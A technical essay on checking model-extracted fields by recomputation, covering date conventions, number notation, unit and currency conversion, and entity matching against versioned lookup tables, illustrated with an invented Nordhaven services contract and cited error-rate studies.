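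Most of the remaining errors did not involve calendars. Of 20 errors that Su and colleagues examined in the best model, it had missed the expression entirely in 14 and chosen the wrong operator in only one. This is mildly encouraging for extraction to a schema, because the schema already specifies which date to look for.

Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.1 are long out of date. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) has newer figures, though only for small models. On 500 realistic questions about time zones, clock changes, business days and week numbers, GPT-5-nano answered 73.2% exactly right and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8%. The largest models of late 2026 would probably do much better. Recomputing dates is still worthwhile even if a model makes few calendar errors, because the record shows an auditor which anchor and convention produced the date.

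#### Code that runs can still be wrong

Su and colleagues ran all the code that Claude wrote for the training data and discarded any that crashed. They say this ensures "syntactically and semantically valid" code, but it ensures only that the code runs, not that it matches the meaning of the text.

Some examples in the SCATE manual are inconsistent. It translates "a year ago" with `Before` in one place and with `Last` in another. With 13 September 1595 as the anchor, `Before` returns a single day, 13 September 1594, while `Last` returns the entire year up to the anchor. The manual also gives February 1997 as the meaning of "last February" written on 1 March 1998, but both the rule one line earlier and the definition of `Last` give February 1998. In the printed output for the week after Friday 12 April 2024, the week starts on Tuesday 16 April, although SCATE follows the ISO calendar, in which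 weeks start on Monday.

Filtering out crashes removes none of these errors. A type check would catch one of them. If a date field accepts only single-day intervals, the year-long result for "a year ago" stops the replay. No type check will catch the wrong February, because it is a whole month like the right one. For errors like this, the registry needs test cases with answers worked out by hand.

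For vague phrases such as "within a few days", the manual's instruction is to leave the number unspecified, which is sensible. No function can then produce an exact date, and a schema that requires one will encourage the model to make up a number.

### Eighteen months from 1 April

The term of the Nordhaven services, written as a SCATE interval, is [2025-04-01, 2026-10-01). The correct `end_date` is 30 September 2026 if the schema defines the field as the last day of the term, or 1 October 2026 if it defines the field as the first moment after the term. Both values describe the same eighteen months, so the checker needs the schema to choose between them.

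A legal rule can change when a period ends. The English text of the German Civil Code, in *Division 4. Periods of time and fixed dates*, distinguishes periods that begin with an event from periods that begin at the start of a day. If a delivery on the afternoon of 1 April 2025 triggers an eighteen-month period, the delivery day doesn't count and the period ends on 1 October 2026. If the period begins at the start of 1 April, that day counts and the period ends on 30 September 2026. A stored value of 2026-10-01 could therefore be the last day of the first period or the day after the second one ends.

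Lawyers also have trouble computing time limits. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71 of the Council* (1971) sets the EU's rules for counting time in acts of its institutions. Wicke (2012), in *Computation of Time Limits*, points out that a later set of European model rules copied the regulation's wording. Read literally, that wording seems to make a one-month period triggered on 16 January end on 17 February, whereas under most national laws it would end on 16 February.

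Wicke also notes that two sets of model rules for contracts apply only where the parties haven't dealt with the matter themselves. A schema's conventions should likewise be defaults that a clause in the document can override if the model cites it.

#### The length of a term

Some fields require the reverse calculation, from two dates to a duration. Suppose the schema had a field for the length of the term in days. There are 365 + 183 = 548 days from 1 April 2025 to 1 October 2026. A function that subtracts the stored start date from the stored end date, 30 September 2026, gets 547 because subtraction leaves out the last day. The error is larger in whole months, because the same function finds seventeen months and 29 days and rounds down to seventeen instead of eighteen.

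Financial contracts may count days differently. Under a 30/360 convention, every month has 30 days and every year 360, so the 18-month term is 18 × 30 = 540 days. On a loan of €1,000,000 at 6% a year, 540/360 of a year gives €90,000 in interest, while 548/365 gives €90,082.19. The difference comes from the convention, not from rounding, and a tolerance wide enough to accept both amounts would let through a value computed under a convention the loan agreement doesn't use.

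If a model could choose the convention freely, it could justify 540, 547 or 548 days for the same contract. The parameter check prevents this by requiring a citation for the convention, such as "interest accrues on a 30/360 basis".

### Months of unequal length

Adding one month to 31 January 2025 gives 31 February, which doesn't exist. Most date libraries return 28 February, the last day of the month. The EU regulation applies the same rule to periods in months or years. Some software instead carries the extra days over and returns 3 March.

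Even with the usual rule, the result depends on whether months are added all at once or one at a time. Adding two months to 31 January gives 31 March, but adding one month twice gives 28 February and then 28 March. A registry function for monthly payments should therefore calculate every due date from the original start date, so that one short month doesn't shift all later payments.

The function for `end_date` has a similar flaw. It adds the months and then goes back one day, which works for a contract that starts on 1 April but not for a six-month contract that starts on 31 August 2025. Adding six months gives 28 February 2026, since February has no 31st, and going back one day gives 27 February, a day too early. Reversing the steps fixes that case but breaks others. For a one-month contract that starts on 1 March, the function would go back to 28 February and then forward to 28 March instead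 of 31 March. The function should go back a day only if the target date exists, and otherwise return the last day of the month.

### Business days, deadlines and time zones

Computing a deadline in working days requires a list of local holidays. Suppose a payment is due five working days after Tuesday 15 April 2025, just before Easter. Skipping only weekends gives 22 April. In Germany, Good Friday and Easter Monday are holidays, which moves the date to 24 April. Denmark also has a holiday on the Thursday before Easter, so the date there is 25 April. The regulation on EUR-Lex leaves the list of holidays to each member state.

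For a contract between parties in two countries, someone also has to decide which holidays count. The model rules that Wicke compares differ on this. One set uses the holidays at the recipient's address or the place of performance, and the other uses those at the place of business of the party that has to act.

Many legal systems extend a deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday to the next working day, but this rule shouldn't apply to every field that holds an end date. The EU regulation extends deadlines this way, except for the date on which a legal act expires. A schema with both a payment deadline and an expiry date should give each field its own rule.

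A date taken from a timestamp depends on the time zone. An email sent from New York at 23:30 on 31 March arrives in Copenhagen on 1 April, so a notice period that starts with the email can shift by a day. When the clocks go forward, the time can jump from 1:59 to 3:00, so the local times in between don't exist. When they go back, an hour repeats, so each local time in that hour refers to two different moments.

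*When 1+1 ≠ 2* handles these cases with answer forms that a registry could also use. Its benchmark allows an abstention when no valid time exists, a pair of times when two are valid, and an interval that excludes its endpoint.

Governments change their clock rules and holidays, sometimes at short notice, so the checker should record which versions of the clock-rule and holiday lists it used, just as it records the version of the function registry.

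### A schema entry for a date

For the Nordhaven end date, the entry could look like this:

```
"end_date": {
  "type": "date",
  "meaning": "last day of the services",
  "anchor": "start_date",
  "first_day_counts": true,
  "if_day_missing": "last day of the month",
  "if_weekend_or_holiday": "keep",
  "numeric_date_order": "day-month-year",
  "time_zone": "Europe/Copenhagen",
  "cited_clause_may_override": true
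}
```

Naming `start_date` as the anchor links the end date's record to the start date's, so the checker recomputes the start date first and counts from the result. If the start date fails, the end date check should return "cannot run", even if the submitted 2026-09-30 is correct. A field for the length of the term would also need a unit and a day count, and a deadline in business days would need a holiday list.

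## Numbers, units and currencies

The schema for the Nordhaven contract sets the full stop as the decimal mark, so "12.4" can only mean twelve and four tenths. Without that setting, "12.400" could mean 12,400, as in a Danish contract, or 12.4, as in a British one. A printed number may also need a unit conversion, an exchange rate or a scale from a table heading before it matches the field. Each of these adds a parameter to the derivation record.

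### Reading a printed number

Suppose the contract were in Danish and gave the fees as "12,4", "31,7" and "6,2". A parser that expects English notation and deletes commas would read 124, 317 and 62, and the total would be 503,000 euros, ten times too high. A stricter parser would reject "12,4", because an English thousands separator always has three digits after it. Few forms would then remain ambiguous, mainly numbers like "12.400" with one separator and three digits after it. For those, the schema can specify the decimal mark, or the model can cite another number in the document that has both separators, such as "1.250,75".

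Mistakes of this kind have caused false rejects in MGSM, a well-known test of 250 school mathematics problems in eleven languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined a common grading script for the test. The script deleted commas and treated every full stop as a decimal mark, so it read "2.000", meaning two thousand in a French answer, as 2. Accepting French notation raised GPT-5's score on the French problems by 10 points, to 90%. Gemma 3 27B scored only 45.2% in Bengali, mainly because it often answered in Bengali digits, which the script did not accept.

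Other notations need their own rules:

| Printed text | Possible values | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 12,34,567 | 1,234,567 | a function for Indian digit grouping |
| 3.5 crore | 35,000,000 | the value of a crore, 10 million |
| (1,250) | −1,250 or 1,250 | the meaning of the field |
| – | 0 or no value | the table's key, or a rule in the schema |
| 15% | 0.15 or 15 | the field's storage format |
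| 8.23 × 10³ | 8,230 | a function for scientific notation |

Indian notation groups the last three digits and then every two, so a lakh (100,000) appears as 1,00,000. A parser that accepts only groups of three would reject it. Chinese accounts often use units of 10,000, which can also cause errors. In one example from *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026), a small model had to give retained earnings in units of 10,000 yuan. The correct figure was 75,991.92, but the model gave 7,599.19, as if it had divided by 100,000.

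The record should hold the sign of a bracketed number as a separate parameter, as Inline XBRL does. A dash in a financial table usually means zero, but in a table of measurements it may mean that nobody took the measurement. A dash can also be a minus sign or part of a range such as "5–10".

An amount written in words has no decimal mark to misread, although the German word "Billion" means a million million. Cheques and many contracts give an amount in both words and digits, so each can be checked against the other. *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a task in which models read both amounts from a cheque and return each as a number. A derivation record could cite both forms, and the replay could stop if they disagree.

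Scientific notation is easy to overlook. Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, found that it caused most of the rejections by a strict parser, which accepted 8.23e3 but not 8.23 × 10³. PDF conversion can also lose the superscript, which changes the text to "8.23 × 103", or 847.69.

A database can store 15% as 15 or as 0.15, and mixing the two produces hundredfold errors, which also appear in the benchmark FinanceBench. The schema has to specify the format, because 0.5 could mean 0.5% or 50%, and a range check can't show which. It should also distinguish percentages from percentage points. A margin that goes from 4% to 5% rises by one percentage point, or by 25%. *FinanceReasoning* (2025), a benchmark of financial calculations, lists percentage formats, unit conversions and signs among the main areas where models need to improve on its easier problems.

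### Keeping the amount as written

An open project uses a model to extract spending from US appropriations bills, which allocate federal money, and stores each printed amount beside its parsed value. One record has the text "$2,285,513,000" and the integer 2285513000. According to the project's guide, *How Verification Works*, a program searches the bill for the text and checks that the integer agrees with it. If the model had dropped a digit and written 228551300, the check would return "mismatch", a status listed on the project's reference page, *verification.json Fields*. In the project's example data, the program found all 1,522 amounts in the bills and no mismatches.

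These bills are an easy case because their amounts are all printed in full dollars with the same separators. The check can't show that the model assigned an amount to the right account. Of the 1,522 amounts, 725 appear more than once in their bill, and one bill contains "$5,000,000" fifty times. Storing the position of the cited amount, as a derivation record does, would show which occurrence the model used, but not whether it was the right one.

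The same comparison finds more errors when the numbers need converting. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, built a database of crystal properties from research papers. Their software requires the printed text, the parsed number and the converted number to describe the same quantity. This test found stored values that were off by a factor of 100, including five stiffness constants for potassium niobate that were too small. The source used units of 10¹¹ N/m², which is 100 gigapascals, so a printed 2 would mean 200 gigapascals. Changing only the unit label would leave it as 2, and an early version of the software made this kind of mistake.

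### Scales in table headings

The words "in EUR thousands" apply to all three Nordhaven fees, so a record for the design fee alone still needs two spans. The span "12.4" supplies the number, and "in EUR thousands" supplies the currency and the scale:

**12.4 × 1,000 = 12,400 euros**

On its own, "12.4" supports a design fee of twelve euros and forty cents.

Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, measured how often a wrong scale gets past a quotation check. Ten small open models each answered 1,000 questions about recent company filings with the SEC. Each answer included a number, its scale, the page and a quotation. The checker tested whether the quotation was on the page and contained the number, but it didn't test the scale. The models gave 944 wrong values that passed every check, and 57% of those, or about 5% of all answers, had the wrong scale or unit.

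Giving models a second attempt after a failed check never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed. The number rose for seven of the ten models, and the rise was statistically significant for four of them. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b from low to high reduced wrong answers that passed from 112 to 56 per 1,000. None of the models had more than 21 billion parameters, and the largest models of late 2026 would probably make fewer of these errors.

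Nandula suggests requiring models to also quote the column heading and the statement of units, and checking how both relate to the number. However, for 30 of the 875 questions that had an answer, the page with the figure had no statement of units, so a record must be able to cite a heading from elsewhere in the document.

Even if a scale heading appears in the cited text, it may not apply to the number being checked. Many income statements have a heading such as "in millions, except per share amounts". Under that heading, earnings per share of 2.15 means $2.15, not $2.15 million. The checker can test whether the heading and the number belong to the same table, but the schema also has to mark per-share fields as unscaled.

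Training a model to predict scales works well for the common ones. *Noise-Robust Financial Numerical Entity Attribute Tagging* (Tsai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict the power of ten for numbers in the text of SEC filings. The model was right 99.1% of the time, but its F1 score was only 0.47 when every scale counted equally, which means it did poorly on rare scales. Some of the reference labels were wrong because they came from the companies' own tags. For example, one company tagged $0.2 million as 200.

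### Unit conversion

A unit conversion is a function with a fixed factor. An inch is exactly 2.54 cm, so a height of 5 ft 11 in is (5 × 12 + 11) × 2.54 = 180.34 cm. In the conversion tables of the US standards agency NIST, exact factors are in bold type and the rest are rounded. The function registry should store each factor in full. A pound is exactly 0.45359237 kg, and rounding it to 0.4536 kg would add 7.63 kg to the computed weight of a million-pound shipment.

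A unit's name may not be enough to determine the conversion factor. Ten gallons is 37.85 litres if the gallons are US, but 45.46 if they are British. The schema or a cited span has to show which gallon is meant, as it does for the order of day and month in a date.

Some models convert units unreliably. Atta-Duncan gave five systems word problems with the quantities restated in smaller units, such as 200 cm for 2 m. Four systems solved at least 97% of them. Mistral Small 4 solved 69.9%, compared with 98.0% of the same problems in their original units, and 265 of its wrong answers were off by an exact power of ten. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. When models compare 110 cm with 1.2 m, they seem to combine separate cues from the numbers and the units instead of first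 converting both to the same unit. Their accuracy falls when the two quantities are close.

Letting both the model and the program convert values can be even worse. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) describes a system that reads experimental limits from plots in physics papers. One paper plotted the square of the quantity that the database needed. Sometimes the model and the program both took the square root, and sometimes neither did. Either mistake made a correctly read value wrong by about eight orders of magnitude.

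Yuan and Ramanathan now have the model return the plotted values and name the quantity, and a reviewed registry converts the values exactly once. The registry also tests whether the values are plausible for the named quantity, in case the model has already converted them. If the registry has no approved conversion, the system sends the paper to a person, as it did for 20 papers in one test. A recomputation check gives similar protection because it calculates the value from the printed text, so a value the model has converted twice won't match.

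#### Temperatures and temperature differences

Converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit takes a factor and an offset, but converting a difference takes only the factor:

**temperature: F = C × 9/5 + 32**

**difference: ΔF = ΔC × 9/5**

A temperature of 10 °C is 50 °F, but a rise of 10 °C is a rise of 18 °F, because the 32-degree offset applies only to readings, not to differences. If a medical note records that a patient's temperature rose by 1.5 °C, the wrong function gives a rise of 34.7 °F instead of 2.7 °F. The printed unit is the same in both cases, so the registry needs two functions and the schema has to specify which one each field uses. Converting a mean of 37.0 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C requires both functions, giving a mean of 98.6 °F and a standard deviation of 0.9 °F.

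#### Unit codes and dimension checks

Software needs a consistent name for each unit. UCUM, the Unified Code for Units of Measure, provides codes that define units as algebraic combinations of other units. The medical standards DICOM and HL7 have adopted it. UCUM has separate codes for US and British gallons, but someone still has to decide which code fits the document. A schema can also limit which codes are allowed. FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging health records, allows only two codes for body temperature, `Cel` and `[degF]`.

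A value can be converted only between units of the same dimension, such as length, mass or length per time, so the checker should stop if a record converts kilograms to centimetres. The pipeline in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* flags such mismatches when it converts extracted values to standard units. It also removes physically impossible values, such as efficiencies above the theoretical limit for a solar cell.

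Recomputing a value works only if the cited span includes the whole unit. Manoj and colleagues found a temperature of 5 K in their data that came from the text "5 kV/cm", an electric field. A dimension check would reject that conversion if the span were "5 kV/cm", but could miss the error if the model cited only "5 k". The checker should therefore reject spans that end in the middle of a word or unit.

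Dimension checks can't catch a wrong unit that has the right dimension. *When Literature Data Mislead Artificial Intelligence in Materials Discovery* (2026) describes a paper that gave conductivity in siemens per metre. A later database recorded the same number in siemens per centimetre, which made the value a hundred times too high. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) calls this a "scale error", meaning that the dimension is right but the value is at least ten times too large or too small, and uses "unit error" for a wrong dimension. A range of plausible values in the schema would catch many scale errors, but not those that fall inside the range.

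#### How many digits to keep

A height of 180.34 cm looks more precise than the 5 ft 11 in it was converted from. If someone measured to the nearest inch, the true height could be from 70.5 to 71.5 inches, or 179.07 to 181.61 cm, so 180 cm is a fairer result. Missouri S&T's guide *Rules for Conversion and Rounding* interprets printed measurements the same way: 3.4 kg means a weight between 3.35 and 3.45 kg.

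NIST's *Unit Conversion* describes conversion as applying a factor, selecting the number of significant digits and rounding. A schema should set a maximum precision as well as a minimum, because a minimum alone would accept both 180 and 180.34. The conversion function should round only once, at the end.

Some printed figures are exact, and rounding them can change their meaning. For example, a legal fence height limit of 6 ft is 182.88 cm, and rounding it to 183 cm would permit a fence that is slightly too tall. Keeping the original value and unit beside the converted one lets users recover the exact figure.

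### Currency conversion

A pound always has the same mass in kilograms, but the value of a euro in dollars changes. At a rate of 1.08 dollars per euro, the Nordhaven total is:

**50,300 × 1.08 = 54,324 dollars**

The contract doesn't contain the exchange rate, so the checker needs an input from outside the document. Unless the schema specifies the rate's source, date and type, and how to round, the same text can give different totals.

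The source of the exchange rate matters because central banks, card companies and data vendors publish different rates. The rate could be taken from the day the parties signed, the day the services started, the day of each payment, or the day the extraction ran. The extraction date is a poor choice because the result would change with every run. Official tables may have no rate for weekends and holidays, so the schema needs a rule for those days, such as using the last rate published before the date.

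A spot exchange rate applies at one moment, while an average rate covers a period. Accountants often convert a year's revenue at the average rate and a year-end balance at the closing rate, so two fields in the same report may need different rates.

Rounding the rate can have a larger effect than rounding the result. At 1.0837 dollars per euro, the €50,300 fee is $54,510.11, but rounding the rate to 1.08 first lowers it by $186.11. Quoting the rate in the other direction can also change the result. If a table gives the 1.08 rate as 0.9259 euros per dollar, dividing 50,300 by that number gives $54,325.52, which would fail an exact comparison with $54,324.

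The model shouldn't make any of these choices. If the rate moved between 1.04 and 1.18 during a year, a model that could pick the date could justify totals from 52,312 to 59,354 dollars. The currency also needs support, since "$" may mean US, Canadian or Australian dollars and "kr" may mean Danish, Norwegian or Swedish kroner.

Few sources seem to report separately how often models get currencies wrong. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark based on SEC filings, groups incorrect currency references with wrong units and scales in one error class. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) classifies combining figures in different currencies as a type of reasoning failure. Neither classification shows whether currency errors are more or less common than the scale errors that Nandula measured.

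A schema can handle currencies in three main ways:

| Policy | Stored total | Support for the rate | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the source currency | EUR 50,300 | none needed | totals in different currencies can't be added |
| Use a rate printed in the document | USD 54,324, if the document prints 1.08 | a cited span | many documents print no rate |
| Use a frozen official table | USD 54,324, if the table gives 1.08 | table version, date and type of rate | someone has to maintain the table |

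Keeping the source currency is the best default, because the checker can recompute the value from the document alone. Anyone who needs dollars can add a second field, `total_fee_usd`, that is computed from the checked euro amount.

A printed rate should take priority when it is part of the agreement. If a contract makes a fee payable in dollars at 1.08 dollars per euro, converting at a market rate would give the wrong amount owed. But the checker has to know what each printed rate applies to. An annual report may use one rate for its year-end balances and another for its revenue, and a citation to either would pass a quotation check.

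For other documents, a frozen table gives the most consistent results. The checker should use a saved copy and record its version or hash, since the publisher may correct old rates. The parameters for the dollar field could then look like this, with an invented table name:

```
"parameters": {
  "amount": {"from_field": "total_fee_eur"},
  "rate": {
    "value": "1.08",
    "quoted_as": "USD per EUR",
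    "table": "official-rates-v3",
    "date": {"from_field": "start_date"},
    "type": "spot"
  },
  "round_result_to": {"value": "0.01", "fixed_by": "schema"}
}
```

The checker looks up the rate in its own copy of the table and returns "cannot run" if the record gives a different rate. Old records should keep pointing to the version of the table they used, as with versions of the Inline XBRL registry.

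## Canonical names and identifiers

The checker has to look up "Nordhaven A/S" in the record-keeper's client table to confirm that its number is C-0417, because the number exists only there and can't be calculated from the name. If someone later adds a second Nordhaven to the table or deletes an old spelling, looking up the same name may return a different number, or none. The derivation record therefore has to name a saved version of the table, as it does for exchange rates.

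Public identifier systems work the same way. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for companies and other legal entities. GLEIF, the foundation that manages the system, has the LEI 506700GE1G29325QX363 (GLEIF, 2025). ROR, the Research Organization Registry, covers universities and other research bodies. Wikidata, a public database that anyone can edit, assigns identifiers to things of every kind. These systems usually list several names for one entity. The standard name is called the canonical name, and the others are aliases.

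If a document prints an identifier, the model should cite that instead of the name. An LEI even contains check digits, which expose most typing errors. Most documents print only names, and the checker then needs up to four steps, each of which can merge two entities or split one:

| Step | How it can merge two entities | How it can split one entity |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve a defined term | an annex gives "the Client" a second meaning | two sections define the company under different names |
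| Clean the name | "A/S" and "AS" become the same suffix | "Müller" becomes "muller", but "Mueller" becomes "mueller" |
| Look up the alias | two companies share a trading name | the table lacks a former name |
| Choose among several hits | the cited number belongs to another party | the cited address is out of date |

### Defined terms and pronouns

Suppose a longer version of the contract includes "The Client pays within thirty days" and the schema has a field for the payer. The client table has no entry for "The Client", so the model has to cite a second span, "Nordhaven A/S (the Client)", at positions 48 to 73. A registry function can test whether that span is worded as a definition and whether it defines the same term.

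The function should also search the rest of the document for other definitions. If an annex names a different company as the Client, the checker should return "cannot run" unless the record cites a rule about which definition applies. A definition such as "Nordhaven A/S and its affiliates" covers several companies, so the function can't map it to a single identifier.

Pronouns are harder to check. In "Nordhaven told the bank that it would withdraw from the loan", "it" could refer to either Nordhaven or the bank. The checker can confirm that the cited name occurs nearby, but not that the model interpreted the pronoun correctly. A schema can avoid this problem by accepting only names and defined terms as evidence.

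### Cleaning the name

Cleaning a name removes differences that shouldn't matter, such as capitals, accents, punctuation and legal suffixes, but too much cleaning can give different companies the same name. For example, "A/S" is a Danish company suffix and "AS" is a Norwegian one, so deleting the slash makes the Danish Nordhaven A/S indistinguishable from a Norwegian Nordhaven AS.

Accents cause the opposite problem. A common way to remove them is to split each accented letter into a base letter and an accent, then drop the accent. This turns Ó into O but leaves Ł unchanged, because Unicode does not define Ł as L plus an accent. An LEI record on lei.info lists a Polish company as both MAKOLAB SPÓŁKA AKCYJNA and MAKOLAB SPOLKA AKCYJNA. The method would turn the first name into MAKOLAB SPOŁKA AKCYJNA, which matches neither listed name.

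Names in Cyrillic or Arabic script have even more variants, since there are several ways to write them in Latin letters. Listing these variants in the table is safer than computing them. GLEIF's *LEI-CDF Version 3.1* (2021), the specification for LEI data, has separate labels for preferred transliterations and automatic ones.

Capozzi and Helbing (2026), in *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis*, measured how well exact matching works on cleaned names from Switzerland's official gazette. Their code lowercases each name, removes punctuation, sorts the words alphabetically and joins them, so "Doe, John" and "John Doe" both become "doejohn". They checked the matches against official company numbers for about a million company entries. Of the pairs of entries with matching names, 73% belonged to the same company, but the method found only 42%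 of all same-company pairs.

Counting wrong pairs overstates how often different companies were merged, because one name shared by ten companies produces 45 wrong pairs. Only 1.4% of the cleaned names covered more than one company. Splits were more common, with 13.6% of company numbers appearing under more than one cleaned name.

### No hit, one hit or several

*Evaluation Cards*, a 2026 paper on reporting AI evaluation results, describes a cautious lookup for model and benchmark names. The software looks for the exact string, then the cleaned string, then the string without a few known suffixes. It stops at the first match and flags the name for a person if there is none. A lookup in this order matches "Nordhaven A/S" to the Danish company before cleaning can confuse it with the Norwegian one.

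A single hit can still be wrong, for instance if a clerk types "Nordhaven AS" for the Danish company. Crossref's *Matching funders in scholarly metadata* describes a program that links the names of research funders to ROR identifiers. The program checks each match against any country given in the name, and Crossref found that leaving out this check would cause many false matches.

A lookup that returns no match is often correct. Annotators found no ROR entry for 1,610 of the 3,505 funder names in Crossref's test set. For such names, the checker should return "cannot run" rather than the closest entry.

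#### Two companies called Nordhaven

Suppose an invoice is addressed to "Nordhaven, Kystvej 8, Aarhus. Company no. 00001234", and the client table has these invented entries:

| ID | Legal name | Alias | Registration number | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-0417 | Nordhaven A/S | Nordhaven | DK 00001234 | Aarhus |
| C-0932 | Nordhaven AS | Nordhaven | NO 000005678 | Bergen |

The alias has two hits, so the model has to cite something that decides between them. Without the character positions, the record could look like this:

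```
{
  "field": "client_id",
  "value": "C-0417",
  "spans": [
    {"id": "s1", "text": "Nordhaven"},
    {"id": "s2", "text": "Company no. 00001234"}
  ],
  "function": "lookup_alias",
  "parameters": {
    "table": "clients-v12",
    "cleaning": "names-v3",
    "name": "s1",
    "alias_matched": "Nordhaven",
    "decided_by": {"column": "registration_number", "span": "s2"}
  }
}
```

The checker finds both entries, compares the cited number with their registration numbers, and keeps C-0417. It should also log C-0932 so an auditor can see which company it ruled out. If the invoice had no company number, "Aarhus" would be enough here. But a registration number is better evidence, because a parent and its subsidiary often share an address, and companies move. If the number and the city point to different companies, the check should stop.

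*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. A matching program scored the pair 0.98 out of 1, but their national ID numbers and fathers' names show that they are different people.

A reader can sometimes identify an entity from evidence that doesn't match any column of the table. *Leveraging the Power of Large Language Models in Entity Linking* (2025) gives the example "Target fell 1.52 or 3 percent", from a text that also mentions the retailers Saks and Home Depot. A reader can infer that this means Target Corporation (Q1046951 in Wikidata) and not Target Australia, but a lookup can't check that inference.

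### Renamed companies, successors and parents

A company's identifier should stay the same when its name or legal form changes. LEI records therefore keep previous legal names and the date each change took effect.

The date matters if another company later takes the old name. Suppose Nordhaven A/S becomes Vestkyst A/S in 2027, and a new company registers as Nordhaven A/S in 2028. An alias table without dates would return both companies for the 2025 contract. With dates, the checker can look up the name as of the agreement date and get C-0417. A 2025 copy of the table would be less reliable, because registers sometimes record a change after it takes effect.

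The schema has to specify whether a field holds the company that signed a contract or, after a merger, its successor. *From raw affiliations to organization identifiers* (Kallipoliti, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes AffRo, a program that links authors' affiliations to ROR and replaces an inactive identifier with those of any successors. That is useful for research statistics, but it would give the wrong signatory for an old contract. A company may also have several successors, which LEI records have allowed since version 3.0 of the format.

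Parents and subsidiaries need separate identifiers too. GLEIF's *Common Data File format* separates data on "who is who" from data on "who owns whom". In a contract database, replacing a subsidiary with its parent would record the wrong debtor. In research data, linking a unit to its parent is often the only option, because ROR rarely lists individual departments. Of the 1,475 links in Kallipoliti and colleagues' test set, 1,096 point to a parent of the unit named in the text. A schema that needs the parent company should have a separate field for it, derived from the checked `client_id` using a saved ownership table.

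### Versions of the table and the matching code

The answer from ROR's public matching service can change while the document stays the same. In *ROR API affiliation search issue*, a thread on ROR's technical forum, Tsai (2026) reported that names such as "Something Tech" returned a museum called The Tech Interactive with a perfect score. The cause was the museum's alias "The Tech". ROR's product manager said that ROR would drop the alias in the next release, after which the same names should no longer match the museum.

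The service also switched to a new default matching method on 26 May 2026, according to ROR's *Default affiliation matching strategy is now single search* (2026). The old method is still available, but a program that doesn't specify a method now uses the new one. ROR's *Announcing a new affiliation matching strategy* (2025) had warned that the new method might do worse on individual names, although it is more accurate overall.

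A checker should run saved code on a saved table. GLEIF (2022) describes complete "Golden Copy" files of LEI data and smaller files that list the changes since an earlier copy. Kallipoliti and colleagues used the January 2024 release of ROR for every program they compared because their annotators had worked from that release.

Some lookup tables change as programs use them. *FIRME* (2026), a system for organizing investors' knowledge, stores aliases from earlier matches and reuses them. A rerun can then give a different answer unless it uses the table as it was before the original lookup.

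### Error rates of exact, fuzzy and learned matching

Fuzzy matching accepts names that are similar but not identical. One common measure, Levenshtein distance, counts the single-character edits needed to turn one name into another. "Nordhaven" and "Nordhagen" are one edit apart, but they could be the same company with a typing error or two different companies. Learned matchers use a model trained on examples or a general language model.

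In the table, precision is the share of proposed matches that are correct, and recall is the share of true matches that the method finds.

| Study | Task | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capozzi and Helbing | Swiss companies | exact, on cleaned names | 73.3% | 42.2% |
| Crossref | research funders | fuzzy, with filters | 93.7% | 60.2% |
| Tsai's forum thread | authors' affiliations | ROR's new method | 97% | 73% |
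| Kallipoliti and colleagues | authors' affiliations | AffRo, rules with fuzzy matching | 96.5% | 91.0% |
| Kallipoliti and colleagues | authors' affiliations | OpenAlex, learned | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Smith and colleagues | sanctions records | weighted similarity score | 84.5% | 99.4% |
| Smith and colleagues | sanctions records | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 99.1% |

The tasks differ too much to rank systems across studies, and scoring rules also affect the results. Crossref's precision rises to 99% and its recall to 81% when the scoring gives common names more weight and accepts alternatives such as some parent organizations. Kallipoliti and colleagues tuned AffRo's settings on the same data they used to test it, which gives it an advantage in their comparison. On a second dataset, its lead over OpenAlex was only 1.5 points.

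The sanctions figures don't show how much the similarity score and GPT-4o differ in false matches. About 77% of the pairs in that dataset are true matches, so even a program that accepted every pair would have about 77% precision. Smith and colleagues' detailed results imply that the similarity score accepted about 62% of the pairs that were different entities, while GPT-4o accepted about 4%. The score's threshold is deliberately low because analysts review the matches. At that threshold, the score would be a poor basis for accepting matches without review. Smith and colleagues found that language models tended to miss true matches when the names were in different scripts or a date or identifier had a small typing error. Even so, six of the nine models they tested had more false matches than missed matches.

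Error rates from very small tests can mislead. Azqueta-Gavaldon and Ramos Cosgrove (2025), in *Beyond Traditional Algorithms*, tested name matching on 65 Portuguese company cases and reported false-positive rates of 40% for Levenshtein distance and 80% for Microsoft Copilot. Their other figures imply that only five cases were true non-matches, so these rates represent two and four errors, respectively.

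### What a rerun proves

A learned entity linker uses the context as well as the name to choose an identifier. In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) used a search program to find 16 candidates for each name and a language model to choose among them. With a simple keyword search, the best version had an F1 score of 86.3, and a trained search model raised it to 88.5. They prompted the language model to return only an identifier or "None of the candidates".

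That last option matters for entities missing from the table, but models don't always use it well. In *It's All About the Confidence* (2026), a study of historical texts, models often linked people and places missing from Wikidata to existing entries. Asking first whether any candidate was right reduced this error on some datasets, but where missing entities were rare, it led to too many others being wrongly labeled as missing. On one such dataset, F1 scores for recognizing missing entities were only 0.129 to 0.167.

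A linker can be deterministic if its operator saves the model, prompt, candidate list and software, and removes randomness from the output. A rerun that returns C-0417 then proves that this system produces C-0417 from this text, but it doesn't show which words or table entry led to the choice. The operator could ask the model for an explanation, but that would be more model output, and the checker couldn't confirm that it describes the real cause.

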